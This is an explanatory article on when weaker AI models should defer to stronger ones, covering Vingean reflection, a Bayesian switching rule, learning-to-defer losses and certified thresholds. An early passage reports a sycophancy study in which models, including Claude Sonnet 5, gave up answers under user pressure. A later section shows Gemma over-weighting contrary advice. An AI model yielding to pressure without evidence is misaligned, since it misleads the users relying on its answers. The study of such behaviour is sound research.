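# Calibrated deference of weaker AI models to stronger models they cannot verify

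## What calibrated deference means and where the question comes from

Calibrated deference means relying on another party's answer as far as that party's reliability warrants. For example, a small language model might choose the first of two possible answers to a hard question, with about 60 percent confidence, and then learn that a more capable model chose the second. The small model cannot check the second answer, because the argument for it may be too long to follow or may depend on a fact the small model lacks. But it may have some evidence of how often the other model is right, and it must decide whether that evidence is good enough to justify switching.

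The *weaker model* has to decide whether to accept an answer from the *stronger model*. "Stronger" means more accurate on the task at hand, and size is a poor guide to that. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a small model built for questions about clinical trials answered 92.7 percent of 1,218 test prompts correctly. Gemma 4 31B-it, a larger general-purpose model from Google, reached 87.5 percent and cost about eight times as much to run, so Gemma is the weaker model on those prompts. When a variant of the small model, trained on the full data, passed a tenth of the prompts to Gemma, accuracy fell from 94.1 percent to 92.9.

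*Deference* means adopting another model's answer because of its source rather than because one has checked it. A model that gives way under pressure may be abandoning an answer it could have defended, or following someone else on a question it could not settle. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) separates these cases with an experiment in which a user pressed an answer on a model in conversations about puzzles. The models tested gave way in 11 of 310 conversations (3.5 percent) about puzzles they solve reliably, and in 114 of 321 (35.5 percent) about puzzles they cannot solve. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave way once in 80 conversations of the first kind and 13 times in 24 of the second. With reasoning set to maximum, which let the models work out the puzzles themselves, two models never adopted the user's answer, one in 548 conversations and the other in 648. In this experiment, then,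 models deferred mostly when they could not check the answer. The experiment does not show whether they deferred to the right degree, because the only reason they had to trust the user was that the user sounded certain.

Deference is *calibrated* when the weaker model assigns the stronger model's answers a probability that matches how often they are right, and adopts an answer when that probability exceeds its confidence in its own answer. *Over-deference* is following the stronger model more than the evidence of its reliability warrants, and *under-deference* is following it less.

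AI safety researchers also use "deference" for something much larger. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, "deferring to AIs" means leaving them nearly all the work of building successor systems, managing risks and making strategic decisions, much of which people cannot check well. This requires assurance about the systems' aims as well as their competence. Adopting an answer to a single question is a far smaller act, and it is easier to study because an experimenter with an answer key can count right and wrong answers.

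### Expecting a win without predicting the moves

The theoretical background is *Vingean reflection*, which means reasoning about an agent more capable than oneself without being able to predict its specific choices. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who ran into this difficulty when he tried to write something like the story of the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes Vinge's account in its article *Vingean uncertainty*.

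The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, made this difficulty a research problem. Suppose an AI system is about to build a successor more intelligent than itself. The system has to reason about the successor abstractly, because it cannot work out what the successor would do in each situation and check whether it approves. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains that if the system could predict the successor's every action, the successor would not be smarter in any way. Fallenstein and Soares wrote a separate technical report on the subject, *Vingean Reflection*, in 2015. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report*, they held that formal models should respect this limit, and that expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, does not.

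The standard illustration is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers could not predict its moves that well, but they ran it anyway. According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, they knew how the program searched through possible continuations, and this gave them a well-founded belief that it was trying to win and doing so effectively. An observer who comes to think more highly of a chess program becomes more confident that it will win, but less confident about its next move.

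A variation on the example that comes closer to deference adds a second player, which Arbital names RandomBlue. It picks each move at random, using the observer's own probabilities for what Deep Blue would do in that position. The observer now has identical expectations about the next move of both players but very different expectations about who will win. If Deep Blue makes a move that the observer thought unlikely, the observer should conclude that it found something good that the observer missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue should be put down to an unlucky random choice. The difference in what to infer depends only on which player made the move. A weaker model that receives a surprising answer from a stronger one is in the observer's position.

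The example also leaves out how likely the machine was to win. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost the 1997 rematch 3.5–2.5, as *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) records. The belief that Deep Blue was trying to win and searching effectively was sound both times, but it was not enough to estimate the probability of a win. That takes a record of results, and calibrated deference depends entirely on such probabilities.

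### From proof to track records

Most early work on Vingean reflection modelled trust as proof. An agent builds a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe, and the successor acts only on what it has proved safe. The agent would naturally reason that the successor will have proved its action safe, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that the action will therefore be safe. The second step requires a formal system to assert that everything provable in a system like itself is true, but theorems of Gödel and Löb show that a sufficiently powerful system that proves this about itself is inconsistent. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. One partial remedy is to give each successor a slightly weaker system than its parent's. System 100 can then prove that whatever system 99 proves is true, and system 99 can do the same for system 98, but the sequence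 ends after a finite number of successors.

The demand is severe because it is general. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent delegating in this way must affirm that any judgement the second agent might ever make is correct, which is a much stronger requirement than approving a single action.

A weaker model deciding whether to trust a stronger model's answer faces a task that differs from Vingean reflection in three ways. First, the stronger model already exists, and the weaker one doesn't have to approve its design. Second, the weaker model usually can't see how the stronger one works, whereas Deep Blue's programmers wrote its search themselves. Third, the weaker model's evidence is statistical, based on how often the stronger one has correctly answered roughly similar questions. It needs a probability that one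 answer is correct, and Löb's theorem doesn't rule that out. The difficulty is judging whether the stronger model's record applies to the question at hand.

In a related case, the stronger system can prove its answer to the weaker one. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) describes an agent with two parts. A sophisticated, untrusted "suggester" proposes a command together with a proof that the command is no worse than a default. A simple "verifier" checks the proof, then issues the command if the proof holds and the default if it does not. The verifier can be far less capable than the suggester, because checking a proof is easier than finding one. It does not defer in the sense used here, because calibrated deference concerns answers that come without a proof or with one the weaker model cannot follow.

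MIRI researchers Fallenstein and Soares called proof the best available formal model of abstract reasoning, but thought it unlikely that real agents would rely on it entirely. A reviewer suggested that the logical obstacles would probably not be a problem for a probabilistic reasoner that judged its own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed with most of this, remarking that humans more or less trust themselves most of the time. But he thought that rules of thumb that approximate an unworkable ideal were unlikely to work well either.

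Later theory moved towards probability. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) studies logical inductors, idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical claims and revise them as they think longer, and shows that such a reasoner can trust its own future beliefs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched comparable results for agents that maximize expected utility. Both works concern a reasoner's trust in its later self. *Abram Demski*, a mentor page from the research training programme MATS, describes a problem with two separate reasoners, in which one inductor represents human scientific progress, another represents progress by AI, and the question is when one should trust the other. This is close to the question about two models, but it still concerns ideal reasoners and leaves open what an actual model should do when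 it is 60 percent confident in its answer and a stronger model gives a different one.

### The rule for two conflicting answers

For the simplest case the arithmetic is short. The question has two possible answers. The weaker model has confidence *p* in its own, the stronger model is right with probability *a*, and the two models' errors are independent. The models disagree, so exactly one of them is right. Either the weaker model is right and the stronger one wrong, which has probability p(1 − a), or the reverse holds, with probability (1 − p)a. After seeing the disagreement, the weaker model's confidence in its own answer should be

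p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a).

If p = 0.6 and a = 0.85, the first product is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 and the second is 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34. Confidence in the original answer drops to 0.09 / 0.43, or about 0.21, and confidence in the stronger model's answer is about 0.79, so the weaker model should switch.

In general, the second product exceeds the first exactly when *a* exceeds *p*, so the weaker model should switch whenever the stronger model's accuracy is higher than its own confidence on this question. That confidence can differ from the weaker model's overall accuracy. A model that is right 60 percent of the time overall may, with good reason, be 90 percent sure of one particular answer. Putting p = 0.9 into the formula gives a confidence of 0.61 after the disagreement, so the model should keep its answer.

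The weaker model's disagreement lowers the probability that the stronger model's answer is correct from 0.85 to 0.79. If the two had agreed, the same reasoning would have given their shared answer a probability of 0.51 / 0.57, or about 0.89. The models agree 57 percent of the time and disagree 43 percent of the time. Weighted by these frequencies, the two probabilities average 0.85.

Adding more answer options changes the probabilities but not the condition. If the example has four options, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three, the probabilities are about 0.19 that the weaker model's answer is correct, 0.72 that the stronger model's is, and 0.09 that both are wrong. Which of the two answers is more likely to be correct still depends only on whether *a* or *p* is larger.

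Two of the assumptions are harder to justify. Real models often make the same mistakes, so their errors are not independent, and *a* is seldom known, especially when nobody has an answer key. The rule also uses *p* without correction, so a weaker model that overrates itself will defer too little even if it knows *a* exactly.

Similar thresholds are already used to decide when a model should defer to a human. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) calls a small model's confidence calibrated when it approximates the probability that the answer is correct. The model answers alone when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise defers to a human. This threshold is meant to keep the error rate low among the model's own answers. In the two-model rule, the threshold is *a*, so the weaker model needs more confidence to keep its own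 answer when the adviser is better. Routing systems, the subject of *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026), decide when a weak model should call on a stronger one at all, and many learn to do this from examples with known answers.

### Calibration is not discrimination

A weaker model can satisfy the definition of calibration without being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, the stronger model gets 85 right. The weaker model gets 5 of the other 15 right, and both models get the remaining 10 wrong.

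Suppose the weaker model assigns every answer it receives an 85 percent chance of being right and adopts them all. It is perfectly calibrated, because 85 percent of the answers are right, and it scores 85. But it treats the 15 wrong answers the same as the 85 right ones. It lacks *discrimination*, the ability to tell which of the stronger model's answers are right. A weaker model with perfect selection would keep its own answer on the 5 questions where it alone is right, defer on the rest, and score 90.

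The same gap between calibration and knowledge appears in chess. Someone who gives each of Deep Blue's 20 legal moves a probability of 5 percent is certain to be well calibrated, as Arbital notes, but has learned nothing about which move it will make.

The two properties can go together. A different weaker model might assign 95 percent to 80 of the answers and 45 percent to the remaining 20. If 76 answers in the first group and 9 in the second are correct, 85 in all, this model is as well calibrated as the one that assigned 85 percent to every answer, and it also identifies 20 answers that deserve suspicion.

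Doubting the stronger model improves the score only if the weaker model has a better answer. Suppose the weaker model overrides the stronger one on ten questions where exactly one of them is right, and its own answer is right on four. It gains four questions and loses six, so the score falls from 85 to 83. To raise the score, it must be right in more than half of such overrides. Always deferring is therefore a strong policy for a weaker model that is bad at telling when the stronger model is wrong, and a score of 85 can't show whether the model weighed the evidence or simply copied. Choosing between the two answers can't help on the 10 questions that both models miss. A weaker model that could spot those questions might usefully withhold an answer or send them to a person, but a count of right answers gives no credit for that.

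### Headroom

In the example, the weaker model gets 5 questions right that the stronger one gets wrong. The share of such questions is the *headroom*, the most that selective deference can gain over always deferring.

Headroom tends to shrink as the capability gap grows. It can never be larger than the stronger model's error rate, because only an error leaves anything to recover, and the weaker model will recover only some of those errors. With independent errors it equals p(1 − a), with *p* now standing for the weaker model's overall accuracy. For a weaker model that is right 60 percent of the time, the figures per 100 questions are these:

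| Stronger model's accuracy | Stronger model's errors | Headroom |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 18 |
| 85% | 15 | 9 |
| 95% | 5 | 3 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.6 |

The gap can also widen because the weaker model gets worse. If the stronger model stays at 85 percent and the weaker one drops from 60 to 30, headroom halves from 9 to 4.5 percent. But a large overall gap could still leave plenty of headroom if the stronger model does poorly in a field where the weaker one does well.

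In the comparison with Gemma, the less accurate model, Gemma was right and the small model wrong on 37 of 1,218 prompts, or 3.0 percent. If the models' errors were independent, there would have been about 78 such prompts, so the two evidently tend to miss the same ones. An "oracle" that always picked the correct answer when either model gave it would have scored about 95.7 percent, compared with 92.7 percent for the small model alone. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* uses this kind of oracle as an upper bound on any rule for passing questions between the two models. A real rule that achieved half of that improvement would have answered about 18 more prompts correctly.

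Small headroom makes good deference hard to detect. At the bottom of the table, a weaker model that copies every answer and one that selects perfectly differ in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so accuracy alone can hardly distinguish them. The experimenter has to look at the probabilities the weaker model assigns, or choose two models close enough in ability that the weaker one is fairly often right when the stronger one is wrong.

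## Rules for deferring learned from labelled examples

The rule for two conflicting answers compares the weaker model's confidence in its own answer with the stronger model's accuracy, which is usually unknown. A program can estimate that accuracy, separately for different kinds of question, if someone has marked enough of the stronger model's past answers as right or wrong. Machine-learning researchers call this *learning to defer*. In the usual setting, a classifier, which sorts inputs into fixed categories, works alongside a human expert. For example, it might label the chest X-rays that are easy for it and leave the others to a radiologist. The same mathematics applies when the expert is another model, as in some experiments.

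The term "learning to defer" dates from 2018. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) introduced the formulation that current methods build on.

### A classifier and a rejector

Each training example consists of an input *x*, its correct category *y*, and the expert's answer *m*. The system uses these examples to learn a *classifier* h(x), which picks a category, and a *rejector* r(x), which equals 0 if the classifier should answer and 1 if the expert should. The expert may know things that are not in *x*, such as a patient's history, and may therefore do better than any classifier could from *x* alone.

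Let *b* be 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let *c* do the same for the expert. The error of the combined system on one example is then

(1 − r)(1 − b) + r(1 − c).

Only one of the two terms counts at a time, because *r* is either 0 or 1. The aim is to minimize the average of this error, and a designer can add a penalty for consulting the expert.

In the best possible pair of functions, the classifier picks the most probable category given *x*, and the rejector defers when the expert's probability of being right on *x* is at least as high as the probability of that category. This is the earlier comparison between *a* and *p*, except that *a* now varies with the input. An expert who is right 70 percent of the time overall may be nearly perfect on one kind of input and very unreliable on another, and the rule can tell the two kinds apart if the difference is visible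 in *x*.

Training cannot minimise the system's error directly, because the error jumps between 0 and 1 and gives no hint of which small change to a network would help. The usual remedy is a *surrogate loss*, a smoother quantity chosen so that whatever minimises it also minimises the real error. A surrogate with this property is *consistent*. Mozannar and Sontag built one by treating deferral as an extra category. A network for K categories gets K + 1 outputs, the last of which means "defer". A softmax, the standard function for turning a network's raw scores into positive shares that sum to 1, gives each category *k* a share s(k) and deferral a share s(defer). The loss on one example is

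−log s(y) − c · log s(defer),

and the finished system follows whichever output has the largest share.

The first term shrinks as the share of the correct category grows, so it rewards the network for learning to answer by itself. The second term rewards a large deferral share, but only on examples that the expert got right. Where the expert was wrong, *c* is 0 and only the ordinary classification loss remains. Where the expert was right, the two terms compete, because the shares must sum to 1. A designer can reduce the weight of the first term on those examples, so that training concentrates on the questions the expert gets wrong. Mozannar and Sontag got better results by tuning this weight, although their proof of consistency holds only when both terms have equal weight.

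To see why the loss leads to the optimal rule, take many examples with the same input, and let *q* be the expert's probability of being right on it. On average, the loss weights −log s(k) by the probability of category *k* and −log s(defer) by *q*. These weights add up to 1 + q, and the loss is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights:

s(k) = P(k | x) / (1 + q), and s(defer) = q / (1 + q).

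All the shares have the same denominator, so deferral has the largest share exactly when *q* is larger than the probability of every category. If two categories have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent and the expert is right 85 percent of the time, the categories' shares are about 0.32 and 0.22 and deferral's share is about 0.46, so the system defers.

Training the classifier and the rejector together can work better than the more obvious approach of training the classifier by itself, training a second model to predict when the expert is right, and comparing the two confidences. Mozannar and Sontag showed this with an example that has two groups of data and a classifier that can only separate categories with a straight line. No straight line works in the larger group, where the expert is always right, but one works well in the smaller group. A classifier trained by itself on all the data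 learns a line that suits neither group, whereas one trained with the rejector fits the smaller group and leaves the larger one to the expert. A language model that has to decide whether to accept another model's answer has usually finished its training, so it can't specialise in this way and only the rejector can still be trained.

### Estimates above 100 percent

The deferral share is not itself the expert's accuracy. Solving s(defer) = q / (1 + q) for *q* gives

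q = s(defer) / (1 − s(defer)).

A deferral share of 0.46 implies an expert accuracy of about 85 percent, and a perfect expert should get a share of exactly one half. But a softmax doesn't cap the share at one half, so a trained network can give deferral a share of 0.6, which implies a probability of 1.5 that the expert is right.

*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) shows that this happens often in practice, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The simulated expert was right 75 percent of the time on five of the categories and 20 percent on the other five. The trained network's estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 1 on 3,940 of the 10,000 test images, although the true figure was never higher than 0.75. Rounding these estimates down to 1 still left an expected calibration error (the average gap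 between a stated probability and how often the event occurs) of 7.58 percent.

An impossible probability can still lead to the right decision, because the system only compares its outputs. Suppose the classifier is useless, there are two categories, and the expert is perfect. The loss is smallest when the categories get shares of 0.25 each and deferral gets 0.5, but a network that gives deferral nearly the whole share makes the same choice. Verma and Nalisnick suggest that training may settle on such solutions. The fault therefore does not undermine consistency, but it matters for calibrated deference, which requires the probability itself to be right, and it would mislead anyone who wanted to know the risk of relying on the expert.

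Their repair is to stop making the outputs compete. In a *one-vs-all* loss each output answers its own yes-or-no question, with a probability *u* that depends only on that output's score. K outputs estimate whether the input belongs to a given category, and the last estimates whether the expert will be right. In the usual logistic form the loss on one example is

−log u(y) − Σ log(1 − u(k)) − c · log u(defer) − (1 − c) · log(1 − u(defer)),

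where the sum runs over the incorrect categories. The last two terms are the standard loss for predicting a yes-or-no event, so u(defer) estimates *q* directly and cannot exceed 1. They also penalise a high estimate whenever the expert turns out to be wrong. The softmax loss does this only indirectly, by increasing the correct category's share at the expense of the others.

In the CIFAR-10 test, the new loss reduced the calibration error from 7.58 to 3.01 percent. Verma and Nalisnick proved that it is also consistent, and its accuracy was similar to or better than the softmax version's. However, the category probabilities no longer sum to 1, and one-vs-all methods may do worse when data are scarce or some categories are very rare.

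One of Verma and Nalisnick's experiments comes close to the case of two models. A classifier learned to sort photographs of skin lesions into seven types, with a second neural network as the expert. The expert was right 74 percent of the time and also received details the classifier did not see, such as the patient's age and gender. Verma and Nalisnick measured the distance between the distributions of the expert's predicted and actual errors, where 0 is a perfect match. It was 26.7 for the softmax loss and 8.0 for one-vs-all. So, given labelled examples and the right loss, a network can learn to estimate fairly well how reliable a better-informed one is.

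### More than one expert

With several experts, each gets its own deferral output, and the system must decide whether to defer and to which expert. This makes the softmax fault more serious, at least in theory. In *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023) showed that the estimate for each expert depends on the deferral shares of all of them, so an error about one is likely to spread to the rest. The one-vs-all loss keeps the estimates separate, but the paper found that neither loss was better in every respect in practice.

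Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) addressed a different weakness. Consistency guarantees assume that training can choose among all possible functions, but a real network can represent only some of them. With the earlier losses, training could miss a perfect division of labour even when the network could represent it. Training with the new losses finds it under stated conditions. The new losses cover joint training of the classifier and rejector, as well as a *two-stage* case in which every predictor is already trained and only the choice among them must be learned. The two-stage case describes a language model that can consult others. The experts may be pre-trained models, and the penalty for consulting each one can include the cost of running it.

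The new method improved accuracy by less than one percentage point over the best earlier method on each of four image collections, but it changed the systems' behaviour much more. On photographs of house numbers, the classifier deferred 73 percent of the time under the new method, compared with 35 and 21 percent under two earlier ones, yet all three systems were about 96 percent accurate.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

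A deferral threshold can come with a guarantee on the error rate. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* tests this with small models that defer to a human. It covers eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from two tests, ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, in which common misconceptions suggest a wrong answer. For each test, the threshold was set using 200 labelled questions.

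The guarantee depends on the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the highest error rate still compatible with the number of errors observed. Suppose a threshold fixed in advance keeps 29 answers and all of them are right. If the true error rate were 10 percent, the probability of this would be 0.9^29, or about 4.7 percent, so we can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 10 percent. Trying several thresholds and keeping the most convenient one makes a lucky result more likely, so the method divides the permitted 5 percent among them. With 20 candidates, the same claim requires 57 answers without an error. The guarantee also assumes that later questions come from the same source as the marked ones.

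Of 22 combinations of model and test, only three received a threshold that kept the error rate below 20 percent, and none received one at 10 percent. The largest Qwen model could answer 99.8 percent of the science questions by itself, with an error rate of 8.1 percent, but only 43.6 percent of TruthfulQA, with an error rate of 14.2 percent. The 200 labelled questions were too few to establish that its error rate on the science questions would stay below 10 percent, although it did.

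The paper also proves two limits on recalibration. Any adjustment that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence leaves the model with the same choices about which answers to keep and which to pass on. It can make the model's stated confidence match its accuracy, but it can't improve discrimination, the model's ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.47 and 0.66. Gemma3-12B answered 89 percent of the science questions correctly but scored 0.51, so its stated confidence was almost no help in identifying its wrong answers.

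The second limit is that *temperature scaling* cannot move a confidence across 50 percent. This common repair uses a single setting to move all confidences closer to 50 percent or further from it. If a model's confidence is always above 50 percent but it is right less than half the time, no setting can calibrate it. The smallest Qwen model was right on 22.4 percent of TruthfulQA, so temperature scaling had to leave a calibration error of at least 27.6 percentage points. The measured error was 28.3 points. *Platt scaling*, which can also shift all confidences up or down, reduced it to 6.0.

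Thresholds did not carry over from one test to the other. When five models used their science thresholds on TruthfulQA, all five exceeded the 20 percent limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. The same calculation could bound a stronger model's error rate, given a graded sample of its answers, but that bound would also hold only for questions like those in the sample.

### Calibrated but uninformative

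A bound on the average error rate doesn't help a weaker model pick out the bad answers. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) analyzed how much this matters in a setting with two kinds of verification. A weak verifier quickly gives each answer a score *W* between 0 and 1. A strong verifier, such as careful inspection by a person, requires more resources, and its verdict is correct by definition. If the weak scores are calibrated, the best policy is to reject answers that score below a lower threshold, accept those above an upper threshold, and use the strong verifier for those in between.

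A strong check costs 1. Accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one carry penalties λ₁ and λ₂, which the designer chooses. If α₀ is the share of answers that are wrong and α₁ the share that are right, the expected cost of an answer with score *W* is the smallest of

1, λ₁(1 − W) / α₀, and λ₂W / α₁,

for checking, accepting and rejecting respectively.

In the earlier example, a stronger model gets 85 of 100 questions right. If both penalties are 2 and the weak verifier gives every answer a score of 0.85, accepting an answer has a loss of 2 × 0.15 / 0.15 = 2. Rejecting it also has a loss of 2, and the best policy is to send all 100 answers for the strong check. Kiyani and colleagues call such a verifier calibrated but uninformative. A verifier with the example's other calibrated scores gives 0.95 to 80 answers and 0.45 to 20. At 0.95, the loss from accepting is only 0.67. At 0.45, the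 loss is 7.3 for accepting and 1.06 for rejecting, so the strong check has the lowest loss. This policy needs 20 strong checks instead of 100 and accepts 4 wrong answers. The two verifiers differ in *sharpness*, meaning how often the scores are close to 0 or 1. Among calibrated verifiers, a sharper one is also better at discrimination.

Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm that doesn't need calibrated scores. It adjusts both thresholds as results come in, and occasionally, at random, sends an answer for the strong check even when the weak score is decisive. These checks are essential because a policy that accepts confident answers without checking any of them gets no evidence that it is accepting wrong ones.

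On small Sudoku puzzles, checking every step with the strong verifier solved 44.2 percent and took 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1 percent with 2.87 strong checks, and the weak verifier alone solved 33.6 percent. The savings were smaller on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, because the weak verifier's scores were less decisive. The algorithm solved 60 percent of these problems with about 2 strong checks each, compared with 63.5 percent and 2.8 checks when it checked everything. Like the weak verifier, a weaker model can see and score a stronger model's answer, but it may have no strong verifier to consult.

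### Deferring to a larger, less accurate model

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* also directly tested deferral between two language models. The small clinical-trials model that outperformed Gemma 4 31B-it passed a share of the 1,218 prompts to Gemma. The study publicly registered its analyses before testing, with deferral as a secondary, descriptive analysis. Alone, the small model scored 92.69% and Gemma 87.52%. The table gives the combined system's accuracy, in percent, for four ways of choosing which prompts to pass on.

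| Share passed to Gemma | Small model's least confident | Learned rule | Random choice | Gemma's most confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.35 | 93.35 | 92.18 | 92.69 |
| 20% | 91.71 | 91.63 | 91.66 | 92.61 |
| 30% | 89.66 | 89.66 | 91.14 | 92.45 |
| 50% | 87.68 | 87.77 | 90.11 | 92.61 |

Passing the small model's 121 least confident answers to the stronger model raised the number of correct answers from 1,129 to 1,137. The study gives no margin of error, and a gain of eight could easily be chance. Passing on the next 122 lost 20 correct answers. When 30 or 50 percent of prompts were passed on, choosing those with the least confident answers was worse than choosing at random.

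The reason is that 61 of the 63 correct answers by which Gemma trailed the small model were in the half of the prompts where the small model was less confident. A model's low confidence in its own answer is therefore not a sufficient reason to defer. The optimal rule compares the model's probability of being correct with the adviser's, and here the adviser's was also lower on those prompts.

A learned rule might have picked up this pattern, but it did no better than a rule based on the small model's confidence. It had little to learn from, since deferring would have corrected a wrong answer on only 37 prompts and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 100 others. Deferring on the prompts where Gemma was most confident left accuracy almost unchanged, and it requires Gemma to answer every prompt first.

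These findings show what can go wrong when a system assumes that the larger model is the better adviser, as a designer without an answer key might reasonably do. They are not evidence of how a weaker model would treat a stronger one, because the model here was deferring to one that was larger but less accurate.

### The need for marked answers

Learning to defer requires *c*, the record of whether the expert was right on each training example. The certified thresholds require 200 marked questions per test, and the policy for weak and strong verification requires a verifier whose verdicts are correct by definition. No such record exists for questions that nobody can mark, so a rule for deferring on them can only be carried over from questions that somebody could mark.

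The rejector also usually decides from *x* alone, before the expert has answered. That makes sense when the expert is a busy radiologist and the aim is to save her time. A weaker model that already has a stronger model's answer can also use what that answer is and whether it matches its own. An adviser might be right 95 percent of the time when it answers "no" and only 60 percent of the time when it answers "yes", but a rule that decides beforehand has to treat both answers as equally reliable.

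## Advice from a model whose accuracy is stated

The methods of the previous section estimate an adviser's accuracy from marked answers. An experimenter can skip that step by telling the weaker model how accurate the adviser is. The weaker model then only has to weigh that figure against its own confidence, so its mistakes can't be due to a lack of evidence about the adviser.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment of this kind at Google DeepMind. A later version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, may have different figures.

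A model first answered a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The wrong option was always 50 percent above or below the true latitude. A second prompt repeated the question and described another language model, trained on the same data, with a known accuracy of, say, 70 percent. It stated that random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time and that the other model's answer had a 70 percent chance of being correct. The first model could then change its answer.

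The adviser gave the same answer as the model, the opposite answer, or none. The adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50 to 100 percent in steps of ten. The model's first answer either stayed visible in the conversation or was replaced with "xx". Google's Gemma 3 12B, the paper's main subject, answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations.

The researchers could hide the model's first answer from it because the model's only record of that answer was the text in its prompt. They could delete that text and still know what the model had answered and how confident it had been. This wouldn't work with people, who remember what they have just said.

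### Measuring confidence before and after the advice

Kumaran and colleagues calculated the model's confidence from the scores it gave each answer, instead of asking it how sure it was. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a *logit*, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. After the words "My answer is:", the logits for "a" and "b" show how strongly the model favours each option. The raw probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers applied temperature scaling, which here meant dividing the logits by 3.3. They chose that value because it best matched confidence to accuracy on 40,000 other questions. For example, if the logit for "a" is 3.3 higher than the logit for "b", the raw confidence in "a" is 96 percent and the adjusted confidence is 73 percent.

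Gemma answered 75.6 percent of those 40,000 questions correctly. After the adjustment, its calibration error was 9 percentage points. Its discrimination score was 0.88, where guessing would give 0.5, so its confidence was a good guide to which answers were wrong.

The researchers compared the model with an ideal observer, which updates the model's initial confidence by Bayes's rule, using the adviser's stated accuracy. If the model is 80 percent confident, its confidence should fall to 63 percent when an adviser with 70 percent accuracy disagrees and rise to 90 percent when that adviser agrees. The comparison always uses confidence in the model's first choice, even if the model later abandons it.

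### Too much weight on contrary advice

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B switched in 85.0 percent of the cases where the adviser disagreed, averaged over all the stated accuracies. It almost never switched when the adviser agreed. It also changed some answers when it received no advice, because it samples its answers at random and a small change in the prompt can alter a close decision. The paper's averages imply that this happened about 12 percent of the time.

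Frequent switching can be reasonable, since some of the advisers were described as more accurate than Gemma. But Kumaran and colleagues found that contrary advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it about 1.1 times as far. Confidence in the first answer was on average 30 percentage points too low after contrary advice, 5 points too high after supporting advice, and almost exactly right without advice. The prompts without advice also invited the model to change its answer, so the invitation can't explain the overreaction.

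The ratio of 2.58 should be interpreted with some caution. It comes from dividing the actual change in confidence by the ideal change on each question, so it can become very large when the ideal change is tiny. If the model is 99 percent confident, disagreement from an adviser with 60 percent accuracy should lower its confidence by only half a percentage point, so a drop of five points gives a ratio of about ten. If the adviser's accuracy is 50 percent, the ideal change is zero and the ratio is undefined. Kumaran and colleagues do not explain how they treated those cases.

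The confidence at which the model switches to the adviser's answer is a more robust measure. The researchers tested advisers with accuracies of 50, 60 and 70 percent, using 10,000 questions for each, and found the confidence below which the model switched more than half the time. Switching dropped abruptly around that point. Under the rule for two conflicting answers, the ideal threshold is the adviser's accuracy. This holds even if the two models share errors, whereas the ideal change in confidence depends on their errors being independent.

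| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal threshold | Gemma's threshold | Odds the advice deserved | Odds Gemma's switching implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.77 | 1 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.5 to 1 | 11.5 to 1 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.96 | 2.3 to 1 | 24 to 1 |

An ideal observer would switch at a confidence of 0.92 only if it believed the adviser was right 92 percent of the time. So Gemma treated an adviser with a stated accuracy of 60 percent as if it were right 92 percent of the time. It still ranked the three advisers correctly, and it switched more often as stated accuracy rose, whether or not its own answer was visible. Above 70 percent it switched nearly every time, so there was no threshold to measure.

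All three advisers were less accurate than Gemma, so the thresholds are evidence of over-deference to weaker models. With a stronger adviser, switching is more often correct, and deferring does harm only on questions where the model has good reason to be confident. Suppose a model is 90 percent confident on each of 100 questions and a real adviser is right on 80 percent of them. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on 26 questions, with the model right on 18 and the adviser right on 8. A model that always defers lowers its score from 90 to 80.

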